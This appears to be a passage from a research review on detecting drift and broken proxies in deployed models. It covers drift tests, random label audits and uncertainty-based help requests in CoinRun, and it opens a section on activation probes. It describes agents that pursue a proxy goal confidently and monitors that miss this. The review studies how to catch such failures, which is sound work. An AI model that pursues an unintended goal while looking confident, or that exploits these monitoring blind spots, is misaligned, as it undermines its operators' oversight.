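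In a later study, Merkow and colleagues followed a different classifier through the same period at Massachusetts General Hospital, using 90,581 X-ray studies. Their monitor combined the images' appearance, the model's outputs and records such as the type of X-ray view. The drift score rose sharply in mid-March 2020 and never returned to its earlier level. This time, performance did change for several findings. Detection of lung opacity improved, while detection of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) got much worse. The AUROC for cardiomegaly was within its normal range in 71% of windows when drift was below the alarm threshold, but in 5% when drift was above it.

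One possible reason, found in the records, is that front-to-back X-rays, which make the heart look larger, rose from under 20% of images to over 40% by mid-2020. In the artificial dataset of Zhang and colleagues, described in the previous section, the X-ray view was a perfect proxy for an enlarged heart. The model at Massachusetts General may have relied on a similar link, or the images may have been harder to read, as Merkow and colleagues suggest. The fall in AUROC doesn't show which explanation is right. Still, tracking a named feature, the X-ray view, pointed to a possible cause, which the overall drift score could not do.

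Merkow and colleagues also criticise the kind of p-value monitoring that Kore and colleagues used. On their data, the p-values fluctuated and often crossed the alarm threshold when nothing substantial had changed, partly because large samples make trivial differences statistically significant. They recommend tracking the size of the difference, with an uncertainty range. That seems right for the corridor game too, where an operator would learn more from "agreement has fallen from 99% to 90%" than from a very small p-value.

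*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru et al., 2026) tests whether a drift alarm means that anything relevant has changed. Its two chest X-ray classifiers represent each image internally as 1,024 numbers, from which the last layer computes 18 outputs. Those outputs depend on only 11 independent combinations of the numbers, so the representation can move in 1,013 independent directions without affecting any output. In six tests that moved it in such directions by different amounts, a monitor of the internal representation raised an alarm every time, and a monitor of the outputs never did. Across 30 kinds of image change, such as blur and rotation, the alarm rate was 97% for the internal monitor and 52% for the output monitor. Both classifiers had missed the study's minimum standard for accuracy, so the results show what drift monitors measure but are only weak evidence about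 clinical safety.

### Drift in learned features

Many deployed systems take in images or free text, which don't come with columns to test, so their monitors usually work on learned features. One kind is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input so that similar inputs get similar lists. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies MMD to batches of embedded queries to a language model to detect customers trying to copy the model. The detector sets its alarm threshold by comparing batches of normal traffic with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks. Model copying is unrelated to a broken proxy, but the same method could monitor the requests that reach an agent.

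In principle, a joint test on embeddings could catch a breakdown without any labels. If the embedding records where both the lamp and the coin are, a change in how they occur together will change its distribution. But an embedding discards information. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs can change while the reduced features stay the same, although they expected this to be very rare unless someone was deliberately trying to evade the test. It may be less rare when a proxy breaks. An agent trained where the lamp nearly always marked the coin could do well without representing the coin's position separately, so a monitor built on its embeddings could miss that position. This favors using an encoder trained separately on a broader task, as Merkow and colleagues did. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) also combines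 such encoders with the model's own outputs. It distinguishes changes in how common a disease is from changes in the images, but it has no category for a changed link between a proxy and the goal.

A monitor can easily overlook correlations, as Microsoft's monitoring of one of its agent systems shows. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates and edits documents for hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules prevent engineers from reading the requests, so a language model classifies each one by features such as intent, tone and type of output. The paper calls these descriptions "proxies", meaning summaries of requests rather than proxies for a goal. A score measures how closely a test set matches real traffic, and a score of 1 means that every feature has the same distribution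 in both.

Levit and colleagues generated two artificial test sets to match a week of real traffic. One preserved the main correlations between features and scored 0.917. The other removed all correlations by drawing every feature independently, which produced odd combinations such as legal documents in a casual tone. It scored 0.897, and both scores counted as "good". The score averages comparisons of single features, so removing every correlation barely lowered it. The system already counts each day how often pairs of feature values occur together, so comparing those counts over time would be a natural addition, but they would still describe only the requests. To detect a broken proxy, the operator would also need a record of whether users got what they wanted. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the system collects are at best a partial substitute.

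Sparse autoencoders offer features that are easier to interpret. They are separate networks that re-express a model's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single recognisable concept. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the features active for an image with the average for the class the model had predicted. With one of their two image classifiers, this reached an average AUROC of 0.924 for recognising images with unfamiliar content, against 0.894 for the best existing method they tested. With the other, the scores were much closer, at 0.896 and 0.893. The method detects novelty in single inputs, and the tests used unfamiliar or corrupted images.

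None of these studies of learned features tests a broken proxy. Monitoring how often a sparse autoencoder's features for chest drains and collapsed lungs are active together might not reveal one, because both features would come from the classifier's own activations. If the classifier had learned to treat a drain as the sign of a collapsed lung, the "collapsed lung" feature might respond to drains, and the two features would keep activating together after the real correlation had broken. A radiologist's reading of a few dozen randomly chosen X-rays would be a better check.

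## How can harmful drift be told from harmless drift?

Drift is harmful when it makes the agent fail more often at the intended goal. With enough labels, an operator can measure this directly, without knowing which feature changed or which proxy the agent follows. Methods without labels have to assume something about how inputs relate to outcomes, which is the relation that changes in a breakdown.

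### A running test of the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas, whose proposal to ignore small rises in error came up in the first section, designed a test that an operator can check after every case:

1. Choose a loss with fixed limits, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The risk is the average loss.
2. Use labelled cases from before deployment to compute an upper bound U on the original risk. The bound may be too low with probability at most δ₁.
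3. As labels arrive in deployment, keep recomputing a lower bound L on the average risk so far. The probability that L is ever too high, at any point, is at most δ₂.
4. Raise an alarm as soon as L > U + m, where m is a margin fixed in advance.

If the drift is harmless, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂, however often the operator checks. When Podkopaev and Ramdas instead recomputed an ordinary confidence bound after every new data point, the false-alarm probability soon exceeded the 10% they had allowed.

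The margin and the uncertainty both delay the alarm. In one simulation with 1,000 labelled cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. With a margin of 5 points, the test could raise an alarm only when the evidence showed that the error had risen by about 7.5 points. In return, the test ignores changes that look serious but do little harm. A classifier of handwritten digits coped with blurred images and images with a zigzag drawn across them, but consistently failed on digits that had moved within the frame, arguably the mildest of these changes to a human eye.

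Because the test averages over the whole deployment, a long period with few failures can hide a sudden break. In the corridor game from the previous section, an agent that follows the lamp fails in 1% of levels before the break and 50% after it. If the break comes after 10,000 levels, the average failure rate takes about 1,140 more levels to reach 6%, even with perfect labels. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms. With δ = 0.001 for each test, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 cases, but false alarms will eventually happen.

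### What late or scarce labels cost

The test also works when labels arrive late, but it can't raise an alarm until they do. In the music-service example of Leest and colleagues, operators have to wait 37 days to learn whether a customer has left. With that delay, an agent that handles 500 cases a day would handle 18,500 between a breakdown and the arrival of the first relevant label.

Small drops in accuracy are hard to detect when labels are scarce. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tabular data, calculates that with 1,280 labelled cases, a drop has to exceed about 4.8 points to stand out from sampling noise. This threshold is conservative because the formula behind it assumes almost nothing about the data. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many labels. An operator who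 labels 2% of 500 daily cases would need 128 days to collect the first 1,280.

### Buying labels by random audit

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss systems that would report an X-ray as normal without a radiologist. UK rules currently prohibit this because a human has to sign the report. Removing the radiologist would end the usual audits, which compare the system's reports with radiologists' reports. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the system classifies as normal. They doubt that reports of harm would be enough, since staff rarely file them for medical devices.

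Random audits are particularly useful for catching a broken proxy. Suppose a classifier relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs and calls an untreated collapsed lung normal. Nobody has a reason to look at that image again, but a random audit can include it. If the classifier instead flags an image that shows a drain but no collapsed lung, a radiologist sees it anyway because the system reported it as abnormal.

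The number of audits needed depends on how often a sound system fails. Suppose 2% of the X-rays that a system calls normal are abnormal, and a breakdown doubles this to 4%. In 600 audited images, we expect 12 misses before the breakdown and 24 after it. An alarm at 19 or more misses would catch the change about 87% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm. Far fewer audits are needed when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checking whether staff still understand research that AI helped to produce, calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% would fail. At a failure rate of 1%, the same chance requires 459 audits. But a single failure is a useful alarm only if a sound system almost never fails.

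Cases that people already check for other reasons are a poor substitute for a random sample. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers developers who release some changes to a language-model system based on an evaluation score alone, as a proxy for the outcome with users, and test other changes on real users. When the link between score and outcome broke, a monitor that used only the changes tested on users detected the break in 1.7% of runs. The paper proposes also testing a random share of the changes released on score alone. Any share above zero keeps the check valid, and a larger share mainly makes it faster.

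The person who supplies the label should not see the system's answer first. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, asked readers at two British hospital trusts to accept or reject an AI system's findings on chest X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement didn't rise at one site, but at the other it rose from about 70% at the start to 83% by the tenth session, according to their fitted model. There were only four readers per site and no independent labels, so the readers may have been learning when to trust the system or becoming less critical of it. An operator who used agreement as the label would have recorded an improvement that might not exist.

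*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends that domain experts regularly inspect a sample of language-model agents' trajectories (the records of their steps), because failures are often not obvious from the final output. Developers also use AI judges to supply labels more cheaply. The judge can change too, so *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether the system or the judge caused a change in the scores.

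Cheap labels are safer in combination with a few good ones. Prediction-powered methods use a second model to predict the error on every case, then correct the predictions with the audited cases:

estimated risk = average predicted error + average of (true error − predicted error) in the audit

Suppose the second model in the corridor game also relies on the lamp, so after the break it still predicts a failure rate of 1%. If 50 of 100 randomly audited levels are failures, the correction is 49 percentage points and the estimate is 50%, which is right. The predictions don't improve the estimate in this case, but they don't hide the break either. Informative predictions make the estimate more precise. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a monitor for weekly batches that uses this added precision to detect a rise in risk sooner, with the same number of human labels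 and the same limit on false alarms. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports much faster detection than with labels alone in an experiment on predicting types of forest cover.

### Estimating errors without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted the running test for operators who get no labels in deployment. They train a second model, the error estimator, on labelled data from before deployment. Its predictions are too inaccurate to average, so they use it only to flag cases that probably have large errors. They choose the cut-off on labelled data so that fewer than 20% of flagged cases are false flags. In deployment, they track the share of cases flagged and subtract the expected share of false flags. They raise an alarm when a lower bound on the remainder exceeds its original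 level by a margin.

In one of their tests, they trained a classifier on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. It did badly on blond-haired men because of spurious correlations in the data. After about 5,000 random images, they began to show it many more photographs of blond-haired men. The error estimator explained only 35% of the variation in the classifier's errors on the original data, but the monitor still behaved much like a version with access to the true errors. A monitor that averaged the predicted errors raised its alarm much later.

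However, the test conditions were favourable. Amoukou and colleagues trained the estimator on a random, labelled part of the same dataset, so it could learn that the classifier failed on blond-haired men before such men became common. In CoinRun, the coin never moved during training, so the estimator would have had no such failures to learn from. In the corridor game, 5,000 labelled levels from before the break would contain about 50 failures, but the estimator could recognise the pattern only if its inputs included the coin's position.

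The method did less well on naturally occurring changes. Amoukou and colleagues trained a separate model for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, then applied each model to the other states and to later years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Its false-alarm guarantee assumes that false flags do not become more common in deployment. That assumption held in about half of the tests, and where it failed, the increase was often below one percentage point.

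Other methods use disagreement between models. Detectron, for example, trains a second classifier to match the original on the training data but disagree with it as much as possible on new cases. If the second classifier can disagree often, the training data do not determine the right answer for those cases. They are close to distinguishing cases. A player who follows the coin and one who follows the lamp would choose the same corridor in 99% of training levels but in only half of the deployed ones. Disagreement does not show which player the agent resembles, though, and Amoukou and colleagues point out that Detectron can raise an alarm about a classifier that is still perfect. In their largest comparison, Detectron caught 98% of harmful changes, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their own method caught 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment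 Without Labels* (2025) presents a newer disagreement method, with a proof that it detects deterioration under certain assumptions about how the data change.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier work has proved that nobody can reliably estimate performance without labels if there are no limits on how the data may change. The recorded inputs can look the same before and after a break, as they did in the corridor game.

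### Replaying the change on old cases

Leest and colleagues use counterfactual model testing to estimate the effect of a new change from old labels. The operator starts with a reference batch of labelled cases and alters it to reproduce the change. If the population has changed, the operator gives more weight to the reference cases that resemble current ones. If the data pipeline has a fault, the operator damages the reference data in the same way, for instance by blanking the columns that a failed database join would have left empty. The operator then runs the model on the altered batch and scores its outputs against the known labels. Repeating the test with one fault repaired gives an estimate of how much that repair would improve the score.

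Their example shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. It follows, over twelve weeks, a model that predicts which customers will leave the music service. The researchers added five pipeline faults to real data. In week 6, a join failed for a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would have helped little. A changed list of payment types mattered more. In week 12, refreshing an out-of-date table would have lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of departing customers the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right.

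In the same case, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues could not establish the cause. But their weighting assumes that cases alike in the features used for weighting still have the same mix of other features and outcomes. A broken proxy can violate this assumption, so the method can miss the breakdown. For example, if an operator weighted the corridor levels by the lamp's position, the estimated success rate would stay at 99%.

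Recording whether the lamp and the coin match would help, but the estimate would still depend on how the weights are capped. Mismatches make up 1% of the reference levels and 50% of the deployed ones, so each mismatched reference level needs a weight of 50. Leest and colleagues capped weights at 5 in their main experiments. With that cap, the estimated failure rate would be about 9% instead of 50%. A higher cap would correct the underestimate, but the result would then depend heavily on a few mismatched reference levels.

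### Changes in feature attributions

The feature attributions in *Explanation Shift* are Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an input to every possible set of the others. The paper's detector is a classifier trained to distinguish attributions on new data from attributions on old data. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than chance, so the monitored model is using its inputs as before.

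Comparing attributions can screen out one kind of harmless drift. If an input has no effect on a model's predictions, its attribution is always zero. When the researchers shifted such an input, a test of the inputs detected the change, while the attributions and predictions stayed the same. Comparing attributions can also help locate the source of drift. For a model trained on 2014 Californian data to predict long commutes, the attributions changed most on 2018 data from Puerto Rico, and citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

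For a linear model with independent inputs, the attribution of input i is

aᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where aᵢ is the input's coefficient, xᵢ its value and μᵢ its average. Now consider a linear model whose only input is the lamp's position, coded as +1 for right and −1 for left, with a coefficient of 1. The average is zero, so the attribution is +1 in half of the levels and −1 in the other half. This is true both before and after the break. The detector's AUROC stays at 0.5 while the success rate falls from 99% to 50%, and more data would not help.

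If the coin's position is added as an unused input, whether the detector can detect the break depends on the type of attribution. If the calculation treats the inputs as independent, the coin's attribution is always zero and the detector misses the break. Some versions that account for correlations would split the credit about equally between the lamp and the coin before the break. In a mismatched level, the lamp's attribution would rise to about 1.5 times its position code and the coin's would have the opposite sign, so the detector could detect the break. Counting mismatches would be simpler, though.

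*Explanation Shift* acknowledges that its method cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, because doing so requires labels. Decker and colleagues add that Amazon and Google sell attribution monitoring, but it is unclear when a change in attributions reliably indicates worse performance. Their method matches each new case to a likely earlier version of it, then estimates how much each changed feature contributed to the loss in performance. This is useful for faults such as specks on a camera lens, but it would not help with the lamp, because the lamp's distribution has not changed.

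### Losses hidden in an average

An average can hide a breakdown even when the labels are good, and improvements elsewhere can hide it completely. For example, if accuracy falls by 18 points for a tenth of patients and rises by 2 points for everyone else, the average does not change.

Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, uses labelled cases from before and after a change to search for subgroups with large losses. The operator first sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum loss that warrant an alarm. SHIFT then tests separately for harm from a change in the mix of cases and harm from a change in outcomes among cases with the same recorded features. A broken proxy can cause the second kind. For example, if the records contain only the lamp's position, a level with the lamp on the right has the same recorded features before and after the break, but following the lamp fails far more often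 afterwards.

To find harm of the second kind, SHIFT uses part of the data to estimate the model's expected loss for each type of case before and after the change. It groups the cases whose estimated loss rose by more than the tolerance, then tests on the remaining data whether the loss in that subgroup actually rose. Using separate data for the test keeps chance patterns from counting as evidence. If the test finds harm, a second stage searches for a small set of features that could explain it.

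Detecting a change confined to a subgroup takes a lot of labels. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each period, SHIFT detected such a change in outcomes 56% of the time, compared with 6% for a test based on MMD. The subgroup must also be identifiable from the recorded features. SHIFT could find that a classifier fails on collapsed lungs without drains only if the records show which patients had drains, because otherwise those patients would be mixed in with the rest.

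In one real case, Singh and colleagues studied a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. When they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of patients at the second hospital. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as the main explanation, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the difference, the test for harm from a changed mix of patients no longer found a significant loss in any subgroup.

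## Does the agent notice that its situation is unfamiliar?

Good labels are slow and expensive to collect, so operators would benefit from an agent that asks for help when conditions are unfamiliar. Developers usually have the agent hand control to a supervisor when a number it already computes, such as the probability it gives to its chosen action, crosses a threshold. This rule can catch a broken proxy only if the number changes in distinguishing cases, and it may not, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may be as confident in its actions as it was in training.

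### The ask-for-help experiment

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly in CoinRun. The "weak agent" learned on levels with the coin at the far right, so it tended to ignore coins placed elsewhere. A second agent, the "expert", learned on levels with randomly placed coins and stood in for a supervisor who knows the right action. Whenever the weak agent asked for help, the expert chose the action for that one time step. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

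At every step, the weak agent computes a score for each possible action, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. It then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of its uncertainty:

- the probability of the most likely action
- the highest logit
- the probability of the action it picked
- the logit of the action it picked
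- the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is highest when all actions are equally likely.

The weak agent asked for help when the entropy was above a threshold, or when one of the other measures was below its threshold. The thresholds came from the original training levels. For example, with a threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asked for help whenever its highest probability was lower than on 80% of training steps.

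The researchers also tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to map normal examples as close as possible to a single central point. The further a new example lands from that point, the higher its anomaly score. They trained the detector on what the weak agent saw in its training levels, using the raw screen images in one version and the agent's latent representation (the activations in the second-to-last layer of its network) in another.

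An agent that always asked for help would play as well as the expert, so the methods have to be compared at equal request rates. Trinh and colleagues did this by plotting average reward against the percentage of time steps on which the agent asked for help. They did not assign a value to the supervisor's time.

### Requests at the far wall

Every method beat having no help, even when the agent asked very rarely. The five uncertainty measures did about equally well, but with them the agent mostly asked for help at the far wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level, which was the real difference from training.

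Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realise at the wall that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. A simpler explanation is that the agent had never stood at the wall without a coin, because in training the coin lay beside the wall and touching it ended the level. A coin in the middle of the level was also new, but it gave an agent moving right no reason to hesitate.

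A late request can still help in CoinRun if there is time to go back for the coin, but it would be much less useful to an agent that had already sent a payment or deleted a file.

On the levels with moved coins, the agent also made requests at almost the same overall rate as in training, even though it was missing coins. A threshold at any percentile of the training values led to requests on very nearly that percentage of steps. An operator watching for a general rise in uncertainty would therefore have seen almost none.

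The anomaly detector outperformed the uncertainty measures when it used the agent's latent representation, but only barely when it used raw images. Trinh and colleagues suggest that a coin may cover too few pixels to stand out against changes in the background, ground and monsters.

None of these methods beat a baseline that asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step. The baseline did significantly better than the uncertainty measures and about as well as the anomaly detector, probably because random requests also come early in a level, before the agent has missed the coin. An agent that asks with 10% probability at each step, for instance, has an 88% chance of asking at least once in any 20 steps. The detector that used the latent representation also spread its requests over the level, and the researchers found no correlation between these requests and the coin's appearance.

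If an agent with a monitor outscores an agent that gets no help, that is weak evidence that the monitor has detected anything. Every request for help gives control to a better player, so even an uninformative rule for when to ask will raise the score. Random requests at the same rate are a fairer comparison, and they take little effort to add to a test.

### Rules trained on the test levels

To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, these policies chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's. An operator could not normally train such a policy before deployment, because the training requires access to the deployment conditions. Both did far better than all the other methods, and even better than the expert playing alone.

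The policy given raw images requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the weak agent's latent representation requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, so its requests were not a response to the coin. It tended to request help near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether to jump and how far. Many coins lay on ledges, so the expert's help there often led to the coin.

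This second policy had in effect learned its own proxy, using ledges in place of coins. It would probably do much worse if the coins moved to open ground. Its high score shows that a rule for requesting help can work well in one set of conditions without detecting the breakdown.

### Did the agent represent the coin?

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's internal state does not represent the coin, because nothing in training rewarded it for doing so. If they are right, adjusting the threshold would not help, since the coin would not affect the monitored numbers. They also conclude more broadly that PPO, the training algorithm they used, fails to capture parts of the world that are not immediately relevant to reward, but results from one algorithm in one game are not enough to establish that.

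Their narrower claim has some support from the CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues, who compared the critic's estimates of future reward on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. They found that the coin made no significant difference. However, a network can represent an object without using it for a particular output. Langosco and colleagues also mapped the pixels that most affected the critic's estimate near the end of a level. The maps highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, which suggests that the coin had some effect there.

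Another CoinRun agent clearly detected coins. *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of that agent's network, found features for several kinds of object, including coins, in the third of its five convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns). The agent's estimated chance of completing the level once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a yellow-brown background shape for a coin. This agent had a different network and played a slightly different version of the game, so Trinh and colleagues' agent may not have had such a feature. The shape was also next to a wall, so the feature may respond to coins only in their usual place, which would make it little use for noticing a coin in the wrong place.

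Research on image classifiers also suggests that a network may still represent a feature it appears to ignore. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko and Izmailov, 2022) found that networks relying heavily on image backgrounds still learned the features of the object itself, sometimes even when the training data contained no counterexamples to the correlation between background and object. Retraining only the last layer, on a small dataset without that correlation, was enough to make the classifier use the object's features. But this doesn't always work. *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues that a network learns the intended features well only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones.

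The most direct evidence in Trinh and colleagues' study comes from the policy trained on the weak agent's latent representation, but it is ambiguous. A policy with the same incentives learned to use the coin when given the raw image, so the coin was at least harder to read from the latent representation. But asking near ledges already worked well, so extracting a faint signal about the coin would have helped little. The policy also received only one layer, and an earlier layer may have contained information that the network later discarded.

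The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that the coin was hard to read from the layer the researchers monitored, which is enough to explain why their methods failed. Probes trained to find the coin at several layers would better test whether the agent represented it anywhere. If an earlier layer recorded the coin, an operator could monitor that layer. If no layer did, the monitor would have to use the raw images.

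### Deciding when to yield control in other environments

Trinh and colleagues studied only one game. In a follow-up, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, introduced YRC-Bench, which tests rules for when an agent should yield control to an expert. They compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five robot-manipulation tasks. This time they put a price on the expert's help. On each step when the expert acts, the score is

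reward − α × (the expert's average reward per step)

where α ranges from 0, for free help, to 1. At α = 1, an agent that always defers to the expert scores about zero. The benchmark combines the results for several values of α into one number.

Two findings agree with the earlier study. Asking at random worked surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. Policies trained on the test conditions did better in 15 of the 19 environments when they could see the raw observations rather than just the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to work alone doesn't acquire useful information about its own uncertainty in a form that is easy to extract.

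Results on anomaly detection differ. In YRC-Bench, rules based on the agent's action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector, in 10 of the 19 environments, whereas in Trinh and colleagues' study the anomaly detector performed better. No method was best in more than three environments, so neither study supports a general ranking.

The kind of change may explain the difference. YRC-Bench includes CoinRun, but its agent trains on easy levels and then plays hard ones, with no deliberate change to the coin's position. An agent that lacks the skill for a harder level may well become less certain of its actions. In one grid world, where the agent has to find a key and open a door, the test grid was larger than the training grid, and a rule based on the highest logit did as well as a policy trained on the test conditions. These tests mostly involve agents that lack skill,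 so they are weak evidence about an agent that plays skilfully but runs past the coin.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the anomaly detector. Danesh and colleagues used its default settings, and they write in their appendix that the agent yields control when the anomaly score is below the threshold, which is the reverse of the rule in the main text. This may be only an error in the description, but if the code did the same, the results would understate what the detector can do.

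YRC-Bench also offers a way to choose a threshold before deployment, when the operator has no access to the expert or the new conditions. The operator trains a deliberately weakened copy of the agent, uses the ordinary agent as a stand-in for the expert, and picks the threshold that works best on the training tasks. Methods that chose a threshold this way collectively beat the others in 14 of the 19 environments. This approach requires some knowledge of how badly the agent will perform in the new conditions.

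However, the rehearsal, like training, won't expose a broken proxy if every level has its coin at the far right. The weakened agent then fails only because it lacks skill, and the chosen rule may respond only to that kind of failure. Adding cases that separate the proxy from the goal would help, but only for proxies already on the watch list.

### Why strong correlations hide unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the general task of recognising inputs unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many common methods test whether the model's features look unusual or its predictions are unconfident, rather than whether the input is new. If the model has learned features that do not distinguish new inputs from old ones, these methods will miss the new inputs.

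An agent is more likely to miss that its situation is unfamiliar when its training data contained a strong proxy. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained classifiers to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds while varying how often each kind of bird appeared against its usual background. They then tested the classifiers on scenes of land or water without birds. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, their detector missed 59.89% of these scenes when bird and background were uncorrelated in training, and 74.39% when they matched in 90% of training images.

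The results varied by about 12 percentage points between training runs, so that increase alone would not be conclusive. But other tests showed the same pattern. With digits on coloured backgrounds, the miss rate for unfamiliar digits in familiar colours rose from 5.4% to 30.45% as the correlation increased. Stronger correlations also made it harder to detect images with neither the objects nor the backgrounds found in the training data. For example, the bird classifiers' miss rate for photographs of house numbers rose from 15.32% to 43.89%.

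Ming and colleagues also prove that a classifier can be highly confident about an input that contains nothing relevant to its task. They assume normally distributed features and a classifier that adds up evidence from the object and the background. If the two classes are equally common and the input contains no evidence about the bird, then

P(waterbird) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2βs))

where s measures how strongly the background points towards water and β is the weight the classifier gives to that evidence. When β is 1, a background with s = 2.3 is enough for 99% confidence. When β is 2, s = 1.15 is enough. The more cleanly the background separated the two classes in training, the larger β is, and the less it takes to make an empty lake look like a certain waterbird.

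These experiments do not test distinguishing cases, because the unfamiliar images have no correct answer among the classes the model knows. In a distinguishing case, such as a landbird photographed over water, the intended feature is present but conflicts with the proxy. A similar calculation suggests when a classifier's uncertainty would reveal the conflict. Suppose the background adds 3 to the log-odds of "waterbird" and the bird's features subtract 3. The log-odds are then zero, so the classifier gives each answer a probability of 50%, which would trigger an alarm. A classifier that ignored the bird's features would have log-odds of 3 and be 95% confident in the wrong answer.

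Uncertainty can therefore reveal a proxy that a model relies on partly, but miss one that it relies on completely. The CoinRun agent seems to rely almost completely on its proxy, since it rarely asked for help when the coin was in the middle of the level.

Measuring distances between features can detect unfamiliar inputs better than measuring confidence. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani et al., 2025) compared 11 existing methods on five image datasets where the unfamiliar images shared misleading cues with the training data. A method that measured the distance to the nearest training images had an average AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.619 for a method that used the classifier's highest class probability. On two datasets, the highest-probability method scored 0.460 and 0.385, which is worse than guessing, so it tended to rank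 unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones.

When Zohrabi and colleagues raised the correlation between bird and background from 50% to 90%, detection generally got worse, especially for methods based on the classifier's outputs. Fine-tuning the network on the bird images also generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based methods. This is another reason to build a monitor on a separately trained network. Avoiding the agent's features is not enough, though. The Deep SVDD detector that worked from raw CoinRun images did so, and it barely beat the uncertainty measures.

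Zohrabi and colleagues' own method, SPROD, raised the average AUROC to 0.850. SPROD computes the average features of each class and finds the training images that these averages misclassify, which are often exceptions such as landbirds over water. It then computes separate class averages for these images, reassigns each training image to the nearest average for its class, and recomputes the averages. A new image's anomaly score is its distance to the nearest average. SPROD therefore depends on exceptions in the training data, and the original CoinRun levels contained none.

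## Can probes of internal activations show which goal the agent is pursuing?

The uncertainty measures and anomaly detectors in the previous section are meant to detect any unusual situation. A probe uses the network's activations to detect one chosen property, such as whether the agent is heading for the coin. What the probe learns to detect depends on its training labels, and it is hard to label which goal an agent is pursuing.

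### Building a probe

1. Run the agent on many cases and record its activations at one or more layers. For a game-playing agent, do this at every step. For a language model, do it at every token (a word or part of a word).
2. Label each case according to whether it has the property.
3. Fit a linear classifier. If h is the list of activations at one token, the score is s = w · h + b, where w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability. In a simpler version, w is the average activation in cases with the property minus the average in cases without it.
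4. Combine the scores over tokens or steps into one score for the case, and raise an alarm if it is above a threshold.

Whether a monitor detects a brief signal can depend on how it combines the probe's scores. Suppose an agent writes 600 tokens, and the probe scores eight of them at 0.95 and the rest at 0.05. The mean is 0.06, which looks harmless, but the mean of the eight highest scores is 0.95. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that uses the eight highest scores. The monitor reads activations that the agent has already computed, so it adds only about three milliseconds per response.

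A probe can target three things that are easy to confuse. In the corridor game from earlier sections, an agent follows a lamp that used to mark the corridor with the coin.

- Whether the proxy is present: is the lamp on the right?
- Whether the goal is met: does the agent get the coin?
- Which of the two drives the action: did the agent go right because of the lamp or because of the coin?

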